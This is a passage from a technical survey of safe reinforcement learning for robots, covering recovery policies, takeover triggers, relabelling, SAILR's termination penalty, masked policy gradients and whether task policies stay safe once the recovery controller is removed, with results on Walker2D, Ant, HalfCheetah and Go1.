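The random starts replace the states that a poor task policy would lead the robot into. They work well if they resemble the states in which the task policy later loses control. They differed in at least one way, because each episode began with the robot almost motionless, whereas a robot that trips while running is already moving fast.

Replaying the recovery policy from the states in which takeovers actually began is a fairer test. On Ant, the same recovery policy succeeded in 91% of replays with the task policy from the full SafeExplorer method, and in 70% with the task policy from a version that did not imitate successful recoveries. The full method's task policy handed over control in states that were easier to recover from, and did so less often (16,366 times against 35,150). As a result, about 1,400 replays failed instead of about 10,400.

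So a success rate of this kind is a property of the pair of policies, not of the recovery policy alone. The numbers are also only illustrative, because each comes from a single training run.

Daneshmand and colleagues attribute Ant's weak recovery policy to its reward, which penalised the large motor commands needed to stabilise this robot. They have not confirmed this with a longer training run or a smaller penalty. They kept the weak policy on purpose, reasoning that recovery controllers on physical robots will be imperfect too.

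### When a frozen recovery policy makes things worse

Daneshmand and colleagues' experiments on Walker2D show how badly a frozen policy can perform. Walker2D is a simulated two-legged robot that falls quickly, about once every 210 steps under plain PPO. They kept the trigger fixed and changed only the recovery policy, with ten seeds for each version.

They first scored each candidate on 200 states in which an unassisted robot had just crossed the trigger's boundary. With nothing controlling it, the robot fell within about 15 to 20 steps in 88 to 97% of these states. The catch rate is the share of these states from which the recovery policy got the robot back to the safe region. It is stricter than the replay figures for Ant, which also include takeovers where the robot was in little danger, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

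| Recovery policy | Falls during training | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO alone) | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% catch rate | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% catch rate | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% catch rate | 115,608 | 30 |

Training went far worse with a recovery controller that rescued the robot from 72% of nearly hopeless states than with no recovery controller. The trigger was tight, so the weak controller took over at every small deviation, including many from which the task policy might have recovered alone. The robot also had little chance to learn to walk, and every fall returned it to the start, where the same thing happened again.

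The two weak controllers did about equally badly, so the harm was not proportional to the catch rate. A recovery policy starts to help this robot at a catch rate somewhere between 72% and 97%, but three controllers on one robot are too few to locate that point or show whether it would be the same elsewhere.

A high catch rate is not sufficient either. With an earlier trigger that measured danger poorly, the 97% controller reduced falls only to between 33,000 and 35,500. The robot could collapse straight down without crossing the boundary, and in 61% of the falls under this trigger, no takeover had occurred during the episode. The 58% controller did less harm with this trigger, with 1.1 to 1.45 times as many falls as PPO alone, because it rarely acted.

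Before task training, the team recommends measuring the recovery policy's catch rate at the boundary where the trigger will operate. The reward a recovery policy earned in its own training did not predict whether it would work here. The test is easy to run in a simulator, which can restore a saved state exactly. Recreating 200 near-falls on a physical robot would be much harder, and with a 72% catch rate the robot would fall in 56 of them.

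If the recovery policy is frozen before task training, the early failures occur while the recovery policy itself is being trained. These failures can happen in a simulator or a controlled rig, but on Ant there were enough of them to offset much of the later reduction in failures.

### Choosing takeovers with the help of earlier learners

A designer may have several reliable methods for rescuing an agent without knowing which lets it learn fastest. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020), a program called the teacher learns which rescue method to use at each stage of a student's training and when to switch to another. It learns this from experience with a succession of students, each a task policy that learns from scratch. The teacher doesn't change the rescue methods, which are fixed in advance.

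Each takeover rule has a set of trigger states and a set of safe states to which it moves the student. The trigger states must include every unsafe state and a complete border around them, so that no single step from outside the border leads to an unsafe state. A takeover therefore happens before the student can reach danger. Every rule in the teacher's library is supposed to meet this condition, so the teacher can try them in any order without endangering a student.

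The student must eventually manage without these takeovers. It earns no reward for a step on which the teacher rescues it, and it has to keep its expected number of rescues below a limit $\tau_i$ and its expected number of violations below a limit $\kappa_i$. If the original task tolerates $\kappa$ violations, the designer chooses the limits so that

$$\tau_i+\kappa_i\le\kappa$$

Even if every rescue by the teacher became a violation after the teacher was removed, the total would still be within what the task allows. This guarantee holds only once the student has learned to stay within its limits, which takes time.

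The teacher's policy is a sequence of takeover rules with two thresholds for each switch. The teacher moves to the next rule when the student's average return is above one threshold and its rate of takeovers is below the other. A teacher with one switch therefore has only four settings, two rules and two thresholds. After each student finishes, Bayesian optimisation, a technique for tuning a few settings with few trials, uses that student's final return to pick the settings for the next student.

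Turchetta and colleagues first tried this on a harder version of Frozen Lake, the grid with dangerous squares. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise, and the student sees the map but not the trigger states. The teacher had three rules:

- When the student comes within one square of danger, put it back where it was a step earlier.
- Do the same within two squares of danger.
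- When the student comes within one square of danger, send it back to the start.

The one-step rules work like a recovery policy and the return to the start works like a reset policy, so the experiment compares the two ideas under matched conditions. Students that always went back to the start did not explore enough to reach the goal. Students trained with a one-step rule found the goal but then stopped improving, because they could undo mistakes that would have been final without the teacher. After 30 students, the teacher had learned to begin with a one-step rule and later switch to returning students to the start. Ten new students trained this way did better than students trained with any single rule, without takeovers, or with an existing curriculum method that has to start afresh with each student.

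In the second environment, Lunar Lander, a spaceship has to land on rugged ground that changes in every episode. The student knows its coordinates but not its distance from the ground, so it can land safely only on the flat landing pad. Each of two takeover rules surrounds the approach to the pad with a funnel, one narrow and one wide, and stops the spaceship when it crosses the funnel's boundary. The teacher learned to start with the narrow funnel, which makes the pad easier to find, and then switch to the wide one, which leaves more of the original environment open.

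| Training | Successful landings in tests | Failures in tests | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sequence | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow funnel only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| No takeovers | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The takeovers, rather than what the teacher learned, reduce training failures by a factor of about 770, since either funnel alone reduces them about as much. The teacher's learned sequence of funnels produces a better final policy than either funnel alone, and one nearly as good as those of students trained without protection. A few failures remain, so the takeovers didn't quite meet the condition for complete safety.

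The sequence also transferred to students that the teacher had not trained with. Students with noisy sensors succeeded in 86.7% of landings after about 3 training failures, compared with 85.5% after about 1,650 for unprotected students. Students with a smaller network did about as well as unprotected ones, with 2 or 3 training failures. This transfer is the strongest argument for learning across learners, because later students benefit from the teacher's search without repeating it.

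Each trial of a sequence in the search requires training a student in full, and 30 full training runs would be a lot for a physical robot. Turchetta and colleagues suggest searching in simulation or on robots with other sensors. They also describe a way to evaluate students under a safe takeover rule, but in the experiments they scored each trained student in the original environment without protection. The table shows that students still failed fairly often in these tests, and the count of training failures presumably excludes those failures.

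### Adapting the safety critic to a changed robot

A robot's behaviour also changes with age. Batteries weaken, joints wear out, and a motor can lose power. A stride that was safe last month may now end in a fall, and a critic trained on the old robot would not predict the fall. Luo and colleagues address this by training a safety critic on records from many versions of an environment, so that it can adapt to a new version from a small amount of data. The versions share the same definition of unsafe but differ in which movements lead to unsafe states.

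They use MAML, a method for meta-learning, which means training a model so that it will be quick to train further. Let $\psi$ be the critic's weights and $\mathcal{L}_i(\psi)$ its error on the data from environment $i$. MAML looks for weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\psi)\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the result of one training step of size $\alpha$ on that environment's data. Ordinary training on the pooled data would minimise the average error before any adaptation, whereas MAML allows a larger initial error if a single step then removes most of it.

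The full method, MESA, has three phases. The critic first learns from the recorded environments. It then trains for some more steps on a small dataset from the new environment. Finally, the agent learns its task in that environment, using the critic and a recovery policy as in Recovery RL while updating both. MESA uses MAML only for the critic and trains the recovery policy in the usual way.

Luo and colleagues tested MESA in five simulations with five seeds each. In the two hardest, HalfCheetah and Ant had lost power in a joint, and the training data came from robots that had lost power in other joints. The researchers compared MESA with Recovery RL trained only on the new robot's data, and with a critic that had learned from the pooled data and then adapted. MESA cut violations in the new environment by up to half without hurting task performance.

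MESA's clearest gains were on HalfCheetah and Ant. In the navigation tasks, the pooled critic did nearly as well, and on a cart with a longer pole MESA was comparable with the alternatives. The team's explanation is that changing the dynamics of the navigation tasks hardly changed which behaviour was safe, so one critic could serve for all versions. Disabling a leg joint changes which behaviour is safe much more, so a critic that averages over several differently damaged robots fits none of them well.

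MESA also did better than the pooled critic when HalfCheetah's joints lost only 5% to 50% of their power, although all the training data came from robots with complete failures. This matters because a designer can't collect data on every possible fault in advance.

This approach requires data from many earlier safety violations. HalfCheetah's training data covered four versions of the robot, with about 400,000 transitions and 14,000 violations for each. Luo and colleagues intend such data to come from accident logs of earlier deployments, which require no further violations if they already exist.

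MESA also needs examples of violations from the new robot. The robot's dataset held 40,000 transitions from random actions, including 2,400 violations, and the reported savings were measured only after this data was collected. Episodes continued after a violation, so one fall could account for many of the 2,400. A quarter of the data worked nearly as well, but an eighth was too little. A robot that has just lost a joint would therefore still need about ten episodes of random, unprotected movement before MESA could adapt its critic.

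## What the task policy learns when it is overridden

Every takeover adds steps to the training data that the task policy did not choose. Suppose the robot on the platform records these four steps.

| Step | Task policy proposes | Robot executes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short step | Short step | 1 |
| 2 | Short step | Short step | 1 |
| 3 | Long stride | Lean back | 0 |
| 4 | Short step | Short step | 1 |

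At step 3, the second policy replaced the task policy's proposed long stride with a lean backward. The next update has to connect the outcome to some action, but neither is quite right, because the robot never took the stride and the lean wasn't the task policy's choice.

Crediting the lean to the task policy is a particular problem for on-policy methods. PPO, for example, makes an action more likely if the return that followed was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse. This calculation is correct only if the task policy chose the action. If the lean is recorded as the task policy's choice and step 4 goes well, the update teaches the task policy to lean back, whether or not its own proposals contributed to the result.

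Deleting step 3 does not fully solve the problem either. The data would then not show that proposing a long stride leads to a takeover, so the task policy could keep proposing it.

### Storing the proposed action

Recovery RL keeps two records of every step. The safety critic and recovery policy learn from the action the robot executed. The task policy learns from the action it proposed, paired with the reward and next state the robot observed. For step 3, the task policy's record therefore contains the long stride, a reward of 0 and the state after the lean. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this relabelling.

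The record is false as a description of the platform, but it accurately describes what happens when the task policy proposes a long stride. With takeovers treated as part of the environment, the dynamics are

$$P'(s'|s,a)=\begin{cases}P(s'|s,a) & \text{if } (s,a)\in\mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}}\\ P(s'|s,a_{\text{rec}}) & \text{if } (s,a)\in\mathcal{T}_{\text{rec}}\end{cases}$$

where $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery policy's action. In this modified environment, the task policy chooses every action itself, so an ordinary algorithm can train it. Any improvement there is also an improvement of the mixed policy in the real environment, because the rewards are the same. This argument assumes that the critic and the recovery policy stay fixed.

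Relabelling suits off-policy learning because a Q-value update needs only a state, an action, and the reward and next state that followed. The agent can therefore store each record and reuse it many times, even after the task policy that proposed the action has changed.

Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the state after the lean has a value of 20. The target for the long stride is then $0+0.99\times 20=19.8$. If a short step from the same place gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with a value of 21, its target is $1+0.99\times 21\approx 21.8$. The task policy learns to prefer the short step, and takeovers at that point become rarer.

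If the task policy's data contained the executed actions instead, the critic could learn the value of leaning back but would have to estimate the long stride's value from similar actions. If that estimate were too high, no later record could correct it, because the trigger would block the stride every time.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this by removing relabelling in the simulated block extraction task, and the agent then rarely completed it. This is strong evidence that relabelling matters for their algorithm, although it comes from only one task.

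Relabelling has two weaknesses that follow from the modified dynamics. First, the task policy learns only how much reward it loses when the recovery policy takes over, not whether its proposed action was dangerous. The robot in the example avoids the long stride only because leaning back wastes a step. If the recovery policy happened to move the robot closer to its goal, relabelling would teach the task policy to propose dangerous strides that trigger a takeover.

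The second is that every blocked action in a given state leads to the same recovery behaviour, so they all have the same true value. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trained the task policy in Recovery RL, improves a policy by following the slope of the estimated Q-value. That slope is small among blocked actions, so the task policy may need random variation to find a permitted action.

### Ending the episode with a penalty

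Wagener and colleagues designed SAILR to penalize the task policy for takeovers. When the second policy takes over, SAILR keeps the task policy's record up to that point, adds the proposed action with a reward of −1, and treats the episode as over. In the example, the record contains only two short steps followed by the long stride with its penalty. The robot keeps walking, and SAILR can use step 4 and later steps to improve its estimate of risk, but the task policy does not learn from them.

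The task policy is in effect learning in a surrogate problem with one extra state, $s_\dagger$, which it can never leave. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of state-action pairs that trigger a takeover. Any action in $\mathcal{I}$ leads to $s_\dagger$, and the reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } (s,a)\in\mathcal{I}\\ 0 & \text{if } s=s_\dagger\\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

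The surrogate has no safety constraint, so an algorithm such as PPO can solve it without the self-tuning penalties that constrained methods need.

A penalty of only 1 is enough because the original rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent receives no reward after a violation. A takeover makes the agent lose all its future reward plus 1, so the agent ends up worse off than it would after the violation that the takeover prevents.

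Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy in the surrogate never triggers a takeover, provided that every state with a blocked action also has a permitted one. SAILR's trigger satisfies this condition when its threshold is zero or more. Without the condition, the best policy can trigger a takeover. For example, suppose a corridor gives a reward of 1 per step for ten steps and ends where every action is blocked. With $\gamma=0.99$, walking down it yields a discounted reward of about 9.6 and a discounted takeover penalty of about 0.9, for a total of 8.7. If the alternative is to stand still for no reward, the best policy walks into the takeover. An undiscounted penalty above 10.6 would prevent this, but a longer corridor would need a larger one.

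### What the penalty guarantees

Suppose the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the surrogate. For any other policy $\pi^*$ that the designer wants to compare it with, Wagener and colleagues prove that

$$V^{\pi^*}(d_0)-V^{\hat\pi}(d_0)\ \le\ \frac{2P(\pi^*)}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon$$

$$\bar V^{\hat\pi}(d_0)\ \le\ \bar Q(d_0,\mu)+\frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\,2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon$$

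Both inequalities describe $\hat\pi$ acting alone in the original environment. The first limits how much reward it loses compared with $\pi^*$. The second limits its risk of a violation to the earlier bound for the mixed policy plus $\varepsilon$.

$P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that $\pi^*$ would trigger a takeover. If a takeover is certain to happen at the first step, $P=1$. If it is certain to happen after 100 steps, $P$ is about 0.37.

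The term $2P/(1-\gamma)$ comes from comparing returns in the two problems. Write $\tilde V$ for the return in the surrogate. A takeover there costs a penalty of 1 and future rewards worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the surrogate understates the value of $\pi^*$ by at most $\big(1+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big)P(\pi^*)$. It never overstates the value of any policy. Together with the definition of $\varepsilon$, this gives

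$$V^{\pi^*}\ \le\ \tilde V^{\pi^*}+\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P(\pi^*)\ \le\ \tilde V^{\hat\pi}+\varepsilon+\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P(\pi^*)\ \le\ V^{\hat\pi}+\varepsilon+\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P(\pi^*)$$

Rounding $1+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ up to $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$ gives the theorem. At $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy has $P=0.05$, SAILR may lose up to 10 points of return under the theorem's bound, or about 5 under the unrounded bound.

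This loss arises because the task policy never learns what lies beyond a takeover. If the quickest safe route on the platform runs along the edge and the trigger blocks it, the robot collects no data past the point of takeover when it tries that route. More training can reduce $\varepsilon$, but only a less restrictive trigger can reduce $P$. Wagener and colleagues show that, among the rules with a zero threshold and the lowest achievable risk, the rule based on the safest possible policy leaves the most room to explore, but computing that policy exactly would require solving the safety problem first.

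The second inequality is demanding because $\varepsilon$ is measured in reward but added to a probability. On the 100-point scale, a policy one point short of the best surrogate return has $\varepsilon=1$, so the safety bound allows any level of risk.

A larger penalty helps. With a penalty of size $|\tilde R|$, the last term in the safety bound becomes $\varepsilon/|\tilde R|$, and the multiplier of $P$ in the reward bound becomes $|\tilde R|+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. When $\gamma=0.99$, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 divides the safety term by 100 but only nearly doubles the reward multiplier, from 101 to 200. A larger penalty might also make the problem harder to learn, which would increase $\varepsilon$.

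### SAILR in simulation

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with PPO on two simulated tasks. In one, a point robot earned reward for following a circle at high speed but had to stay inside a region smaller than the circle. In the other, HalfCheetah earned reward for running fast while one of its links had to stay within a range of heights. All three comparison methods treated safety as a constraint, and one also used a conservative safety critic to filter actions.

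On the point robot, the second policy simply braked. The team estimated its risk in three ways, with a learned Q-network, with an accurate dynamics model and with a deliberately biased one. Over 10 seeds, all three versions had fewer violations during training, were safer after training and achieved higher final return than every comparison method.

On HalfCheetah, over 8 seeds, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the comparison methods, and its final return was comparable to CPO's. Two versions estimated risk with a controller that planned several steps ahead, and the policies they trained were consistently safe on their own.

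The third version used a simple rule based on the link's predicted height after the proposed action. It had no violations during training, but the task policy was consistently unsafe once the team removed the second policy. The team suspects that the rule sometimes blocked every available action, as in the corridor example. If so, the task policy could not have avoided takeovers in those states.

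These comparisons partly measure the value of prior knowledge. SAILR had a braking controller, a dynamics model or a hand-written rule, depending on the version, while the constrained methods had to learn what was unsafe from their own violations. The main experiments also estimated risk with a cost that rises as the agent approaches the unsafe region, which makes takeovers more cautious than they would be with the 0-or-1 cost used in the theory.

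### Leaving takeovers out of the gradient

Ending the record at the first takeover wastes a lot of data when takeovers are frequent, as they are early in SafeExplorer's training. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore let the episode continue and remove only the recovery policy's actions from the task policy's update, which they call masking.

The method follows from writing out the probability of a trajectory $\tau$. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the task policy, $\mu$ the recovery policy and $\mathcal{R}$ the safe region. Then

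$$p_\theta(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal{R}}\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\prod_{t:\,s_t\notin\mathcal{R}}\mu(a_t|s_t)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

The expected return of the mixed policy, $J^{\text{mix}}$, is the average of the return $G(\tau)$ over these trajectories. To improve it, the algorithm needs to know how $J^{\text{mix}}$ changes with $\theta$. Only the first product contains $\theta$. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum, the gradient is

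$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal{R}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big)\,G(\tau)\right]$$

The sum leaves out every step that the recovery policy controlled, while the return still includes what happened during and after those steps.

In the four-step example, the update would adjust the probabilities of the actions at steps 1, 2 and 4. SafeExplorer's trigger checks only the state, so a takeover at step 3 means the action at step 2 took the robot out of the safe region. If the takeover ends badly, the lower return counts against the action at step 2. Recovery RL and SAILR, whose triggers check the proposed action, count the lower return against the long stride instead.

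The result is exact for this gradient but not for the full algorithm. SafeExplorer uses PPO, which approximates the gradient in several ways. It also divides by the number of steps inside the safe region, which varies from batch to batch. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore claim only that the gradient estimator is unbiased, not the whole algorithm.

### Why importance sampling fails

Importance sampling is the standard way to learn from another policy's actions. It weights each step by $\pi_\theta(a|s)/\mu(a|s)$, so an action counts more if the task policy $\pi_\theta$ is more likely to choose it than the other policy $\mu$ is.

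The weight requires $\mu$ to have a probability density. A deterministic recovery policy always chooses the same action in a given state, so all its probability is on one point, where it has no density, and the ratio is undefined. Capping, a common remedy for extreme weights, doesn't help because there is no weight to cap. The masked gradient avoids the problem because it never evaluates $\mu$.

Adding randomness to the recovery policy makes the weights defined, but they can still have a very large variance. Suppose each policy draws a single number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two means are 0.5 apart. The weights then average 1, but their variance is about 72 billion, because almost every weight is close to zero and a very rare one is enormous. A recovery policy is supposed to act differently from a task policy that has got into trouble, so large gaps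 like this are expected.

Daneshmand and colleagues measured gradient variances up to 13 orders of magnitude higher with importance sampling than with masking. Capping the weights at 10 controlled the variance, but the agent lost 40% of its reward on Ant. The two methods also estimate different quantities. Weighting each step separately generally gives a biased estimate of the gradient of $J^{\text{mix}}$, even when all the weights exist.

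### When masking is valid

The derivation requires that neither the recovery policy nor the safe region depend on $\theta$. If either did, other factors in the trajectory's probability would change with the task policy, and the gradient would need extra terms. SafeExplorer meets this requirement because its recovery policy is frozen and its safe region grows on a fixed schedule.

A trigger that checks the proposed action violates the condition, because the chance of a takeover in a given state then depends on which actions the task policy tends to propose. Daneshmand and colleagues exclude such triggers from their theorem, but Recovery RL, SAILR and Leave No Trace all use them.

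Suppose that in some state the trigger permits one action, which earns 1, and blocks another, after which the recovery policy earns 0.8. If the task policy proposes the blocked action with probability $q$, the expected return is $(1-q)+0.8q=1-0.2q$, so raising $q$ by 0.01 lowers the return by 0.002. Masking removes the takeovers from the gradient and leaves only the permitted action's term, so the predicted drop is 0.01, five times too large. If the takeover earned 2 instead of 0.8, masking would still push the policy to reduce $q$, even though raising $q$ would increase the return.

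Relabelling gives the right answer here because the term for the blocked proposal restores the missing 0.008. It therefore works for the triggers that masking does not cover.

Daneshmand and colleagues describe relabelling as a source of bias when an on-policy method uses it. That seems too strong if the stored proposals are fresh samples from the current task policy, because PPO is then doing ordinary on-policy learning in the modified environment. When the trigger depends only on the state, the proposals made during a takeover have no effect on what follows, so their gradient terms average to zero. These terms still add noise, which masking removes. An average takeover on Ant lasted 159 steps, and each step would add one such term.

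### Giving a takeover an exact value

Masking corrects the gradient but leaves a problem with the critic, the learned value function PPO uses to judge whether an outcome was better than expected. The critic has to estimate values for the states the robot passes through during a takeover. Each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, so errors can build up over a long recovery.

If both the environment and the recovery policy are deterministic, the algorithm can calculate these values instead. From the moment the recovery policy takes over, the robot can follow only one path until it either returns to the safe region or falls. SafeExplorer gives no task reward during a takeover, and a fall ends the episode with a one-time reward $r_{\text{term}}$. For a takeover of $k$ steps, the value at the start is then

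$$V(s_t)=\begin{cases}\gamma^k\,V(s_{t+k}) & \text{if the robot returns to the safe region}\\ \gamma^{k-1}\,r_{\text{term}} & \text{if it falls}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a recovery takes ten steps, $\gamma=0.99$, and the critic values the state where the task policy regains control at 50. The value at the start of the takeover is $0.99^{10}\times 50\approx 45.2$. If the robot instead fell on the tenth step with a terminal reward of −10, the value would be about −9.1.

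These numbers determine what the task policy learns from its last action before the takeover. Suppose that action earned a reward of 1 and the critic had valued the state before it at 50. If the recovery succeeds, the action is worth $1+0.99\times 45.2\approx 45.8$, about 4 less than expected, so the update makes it slightly less likely. If the robot falls, the action is worth about −8.0, and the update discourages it far more strongly.

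The penalty for a successful takeover therefore grows with the time the recovery takes, so nobody has to choose its size. For an average takeover on Ant, a re-entry value of 50 would be worth only about 10 at the start of the takeover. The task policy also gains nothing if the recovery policy happens to move the robot forward, because the recovery steps earn no task reward.

SafeExplorer writes the calculated value into every step of the takeover, not just the first, so the critic's own estimates for the intermediate states do not affect how the task policy's actions are judged. The critic's estimate for the re-entry state still affects this, most of all after long takeovers. PPO's usual advantage calculation gives less weight to later prediction errors, with a factor of $0.99\times 0.95$ per step in these experiments. About half of an error just after a ten-step takeover would count towards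 the action before the takeover. After 159 steps, the share would be about 0.005%, so that action's update would depend almost entirely on the critic's estimate at re-entry.

If the environment or the recovery policy is random, the calculated value is a single sample of the true value, taken from the one path the robot followed. It is correct on average only if the critic's estimate at re-entry is correct. Daneshmand and colleagues suggest averaging several recoveries from the same starting point, which requires a simulator.

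### What masking and the recovery value contributed

The full SafeExplorer method had far fewer falls than the adaptations of Recovery RL and of Yang and colleagues' method. The first adaptation relabels takeover steps, and the second also subtracts a fixed penalty of 1. SafeExplorer averaged 15 falls on HalfCheetah, 866 on Ant and 830 on Go1, while relabelling alone had roughly 85, 60 and 2 times as many. The extra penalty did not reliably help, and on Go1 it coincided with about three times as many falls as relabelling alone. Penalising takeovers while letting the episode continue may therefore be much less effective than ending the episode, as SAILR does.

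To find the source of the improvement, Daneshmand and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. They started with a version that treats the recovery policy's actions as the task policy's own. This version had 11 times as many falls as the full method on HalfCheetah, 5.2 times as many on Ant and 3.4 times as many on Go1.

These figures combine the effect of masking with the effects of two other parts of the full method, the calculated recovery value and a term that imitates successful recoveries. The biased version's reward was still competitive with the full method's, or higher, on HalfCheetah and Go1. This may be because its update makes the recovery policy's actions more likely when they turn out well, which is a crude form of imitation.

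On HalfCheetah, masking with a learned critic and no imitation gave a final reward of 1,982, the lowest of any version. The team thinks this is because masking removes every recovery step from the gradient, so the task policy gets little information near the edge of the safe region, where it needs it most.

Adding the calculated recovery value raised the reward to 3,870, but these results came from only five seeds. In a separate batch of ten seeds, the same version averaged 2,608, so the true gain may be much smaller. On Ant and Go1, the calculated value barely changed the reward, and the large gains came from imitation.

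The team also tested the finished policies with the recovery policy switched off. The benefit of the calculated value on HalfCheetah could then no longer be distinguished from the variation between seeds, and there was no clear benefit on Ant either. On Go1, where the calculated value had made little difference during training, it contributed more than any other part of the method.

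## Whether the agent stays safe without the second policy

Training directly measures the mixed policy's behaviour, which is what matters if the designer keeps the second policy permanently. If the designer removes it when training ends, the task policy has to act safely on its own, and the training data contain little evidence about whether it can.

Daneshmand and colleagues intend their recovery policy to stay in place. On Go1 it still controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training, and they argue that its presence limits falls there. Wagener and colleagues designed SAILR so that the second policy could be removed, so its guarantee covers the task policy acting alone. Removal is most attractive when the second policy takes a lot of resources to keep in place, for example when it is a person.

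### A good score from constant rescue

Suppose the robot on the platform earns a reward of 1 for each step it walks, but loses its balance after every 20 steps. The recovery policy then spends five steps steadying it, and these earn no reward. Over 1,000 steps the robot earns 800, which looks like a fairly good score. Without the recovery policy, it would earn 20 and then fall.

Training may never teach the task policy to stay safe on its own. With relabelling or masking, when the recovery policy takes over successfully, the task policy loses only the reward it would have earned during the rescue. If rescues are quick and reliable, that loss is small.

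Something similar happened on Walker2D. With the best recovery controller, the robot earned an average reward of 636 late in training, while the controller acted on 27% of steps. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched the controller off, the reward dropped to 260. A robot trained by PPO with no recovery policy scored 861 in the same test. The controller had prevented about three quarters of the falls during training, but the task policy trained with it performed much worse on its own than the one trained without it.

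### How far the two returns can differ

Let $J$ be the expected discounted return of the task policy acting alone, and $J^{\text{mix}}$ its return with the recovery policy available. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that

$$|J-J^{\text{mix}}|\ \le\ \frac{2\,r_{\max}\,\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward on any step, and $\beta$ is the share of discounted time that the task policy alone would spend outside the safe region.

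The proof uses the performance difference lemma, a standard result that the difference between two policies' returns equals a sum of advantages. Inside the safe region both policies choose actions the same way, so the advantages average to zero. Outside it, an advantage is the difference between two returns, each no larger than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so it cannot exceed $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The discount weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a share $\beta$ of that total falls outside the region. Multiplying the maximum advantage, the total weight and $\beta$ gives the bound.

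With $\gamma=0.99$, $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.001$, the gap is at most 20, against a maximum return of 100. At $\beta=0.01$ the bound rises to 200, which is uninformative because returns lie between −100 and 100, so no two policies can differ by more than 200. In general, the bound is uninformative once $\beta$ reaches $1-\gamma$.

Staying below that level is difficult. If the task policy leaves the safe region with probability at most $\eta$ per step, the proof guarantees only that $\beta\le\eta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or about $99\eta$ in this example. To guarantee a $\beta$ below 0.01, the policy could leave the region no more than about once in 10,000 steps. This bound covers the worst case, in which the unaided robot never returns to the region.

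$\beta$ cannot be measured from training itself, because the recovery policy takes over whenever the robot crosses the boundary. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore regularly paused training to run the task policy alone. The table gives averages over the last fifth of training, with ten seeds.

| Robot | Return with recovery | Return alone | Steps under recovery | Falls per episode alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
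| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 4.8% | 0.39 |

The gap was close to zero on the two robots that had almost stopped needing recovery, and about 11% of the return on Go1. This pattern is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test its bound numerically, because the theorem applies to discounted returns and the table reports undiscounted sums over up to 1,000 steps. With the $r_{\max}$ of 10 that the team assumes, discounted returns could not exceed 1,000.

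Equal returns also do not guarantee equal safety, and the theorem does not limit the number of falls. Ant lost no reward when it acted alone, but it fell about once in eight episodes. Over all of training in these runs, with recovery available, Ant fell 423 times in at least 8,000 episodes and Go1 fell 911 times in at least 16,000. Both robots therefore averaged at most about 0.06 falls per episode, well below their rates when acting alone.

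### Copying only the recoveries that worked

With masking, the task policy gets no direct instruction about what to do outside the safe region. This matters if the recovery policy is later absent, or if it often fails. SafeExplorer fills the gap with an extra loss that teaches the task policy to imitate the recovery policy:

$$L=-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\log\pi_\theta(b_i|s_i)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ takeover steps in the batch. The recovery policy took action $b_i$ in state $s_i$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the takeover brought the robot back to the safe region and 0 if it ended in a fall, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the imitation. Lowering this loss makes the task policy more likely to choose the actions that led to a successful recovery.

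If $w_i$ were always 1, the method would resemble DAgger, an imitation algorithm in which a learner visits states and a teacher supplies the right action for each. That works well with a reliable teacher, but in Ant the recovery policy, which would be the teacher, often failed.

Daneshmand and colleagues added this loss to a version that already had masking and the calculated recovery value. On Go1, the reward rose from 4,473 to 5,509, and falls dropped from 926 to 830, a change within the variation between seeds. On Ant, the reward rose from 174 to 2,698, and falls dropped from 35,481 to 866. These comparisons use unequal numbers of seeds, five against ten, but that hardly matters for Ant, where a separate ten-seed batch without imitation averaged a reward of only 460.

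The treatment of failed recoveries made a large difference. In an alternative version, the weight depended on how much the critic's value changed during the takeover, so a failed recovery could get a negative weight and push the task policy away from the recovery actions. Ant earned 663 and fell 11,745 times with this version. A recovery can fail because it started too late, so its actions may still have been the best available, and learning to avoid them would do harm. However, none of the nine methods in the main comparison imitated every recovery regardless of outcome, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from imitation and how much from leaving out the failures.

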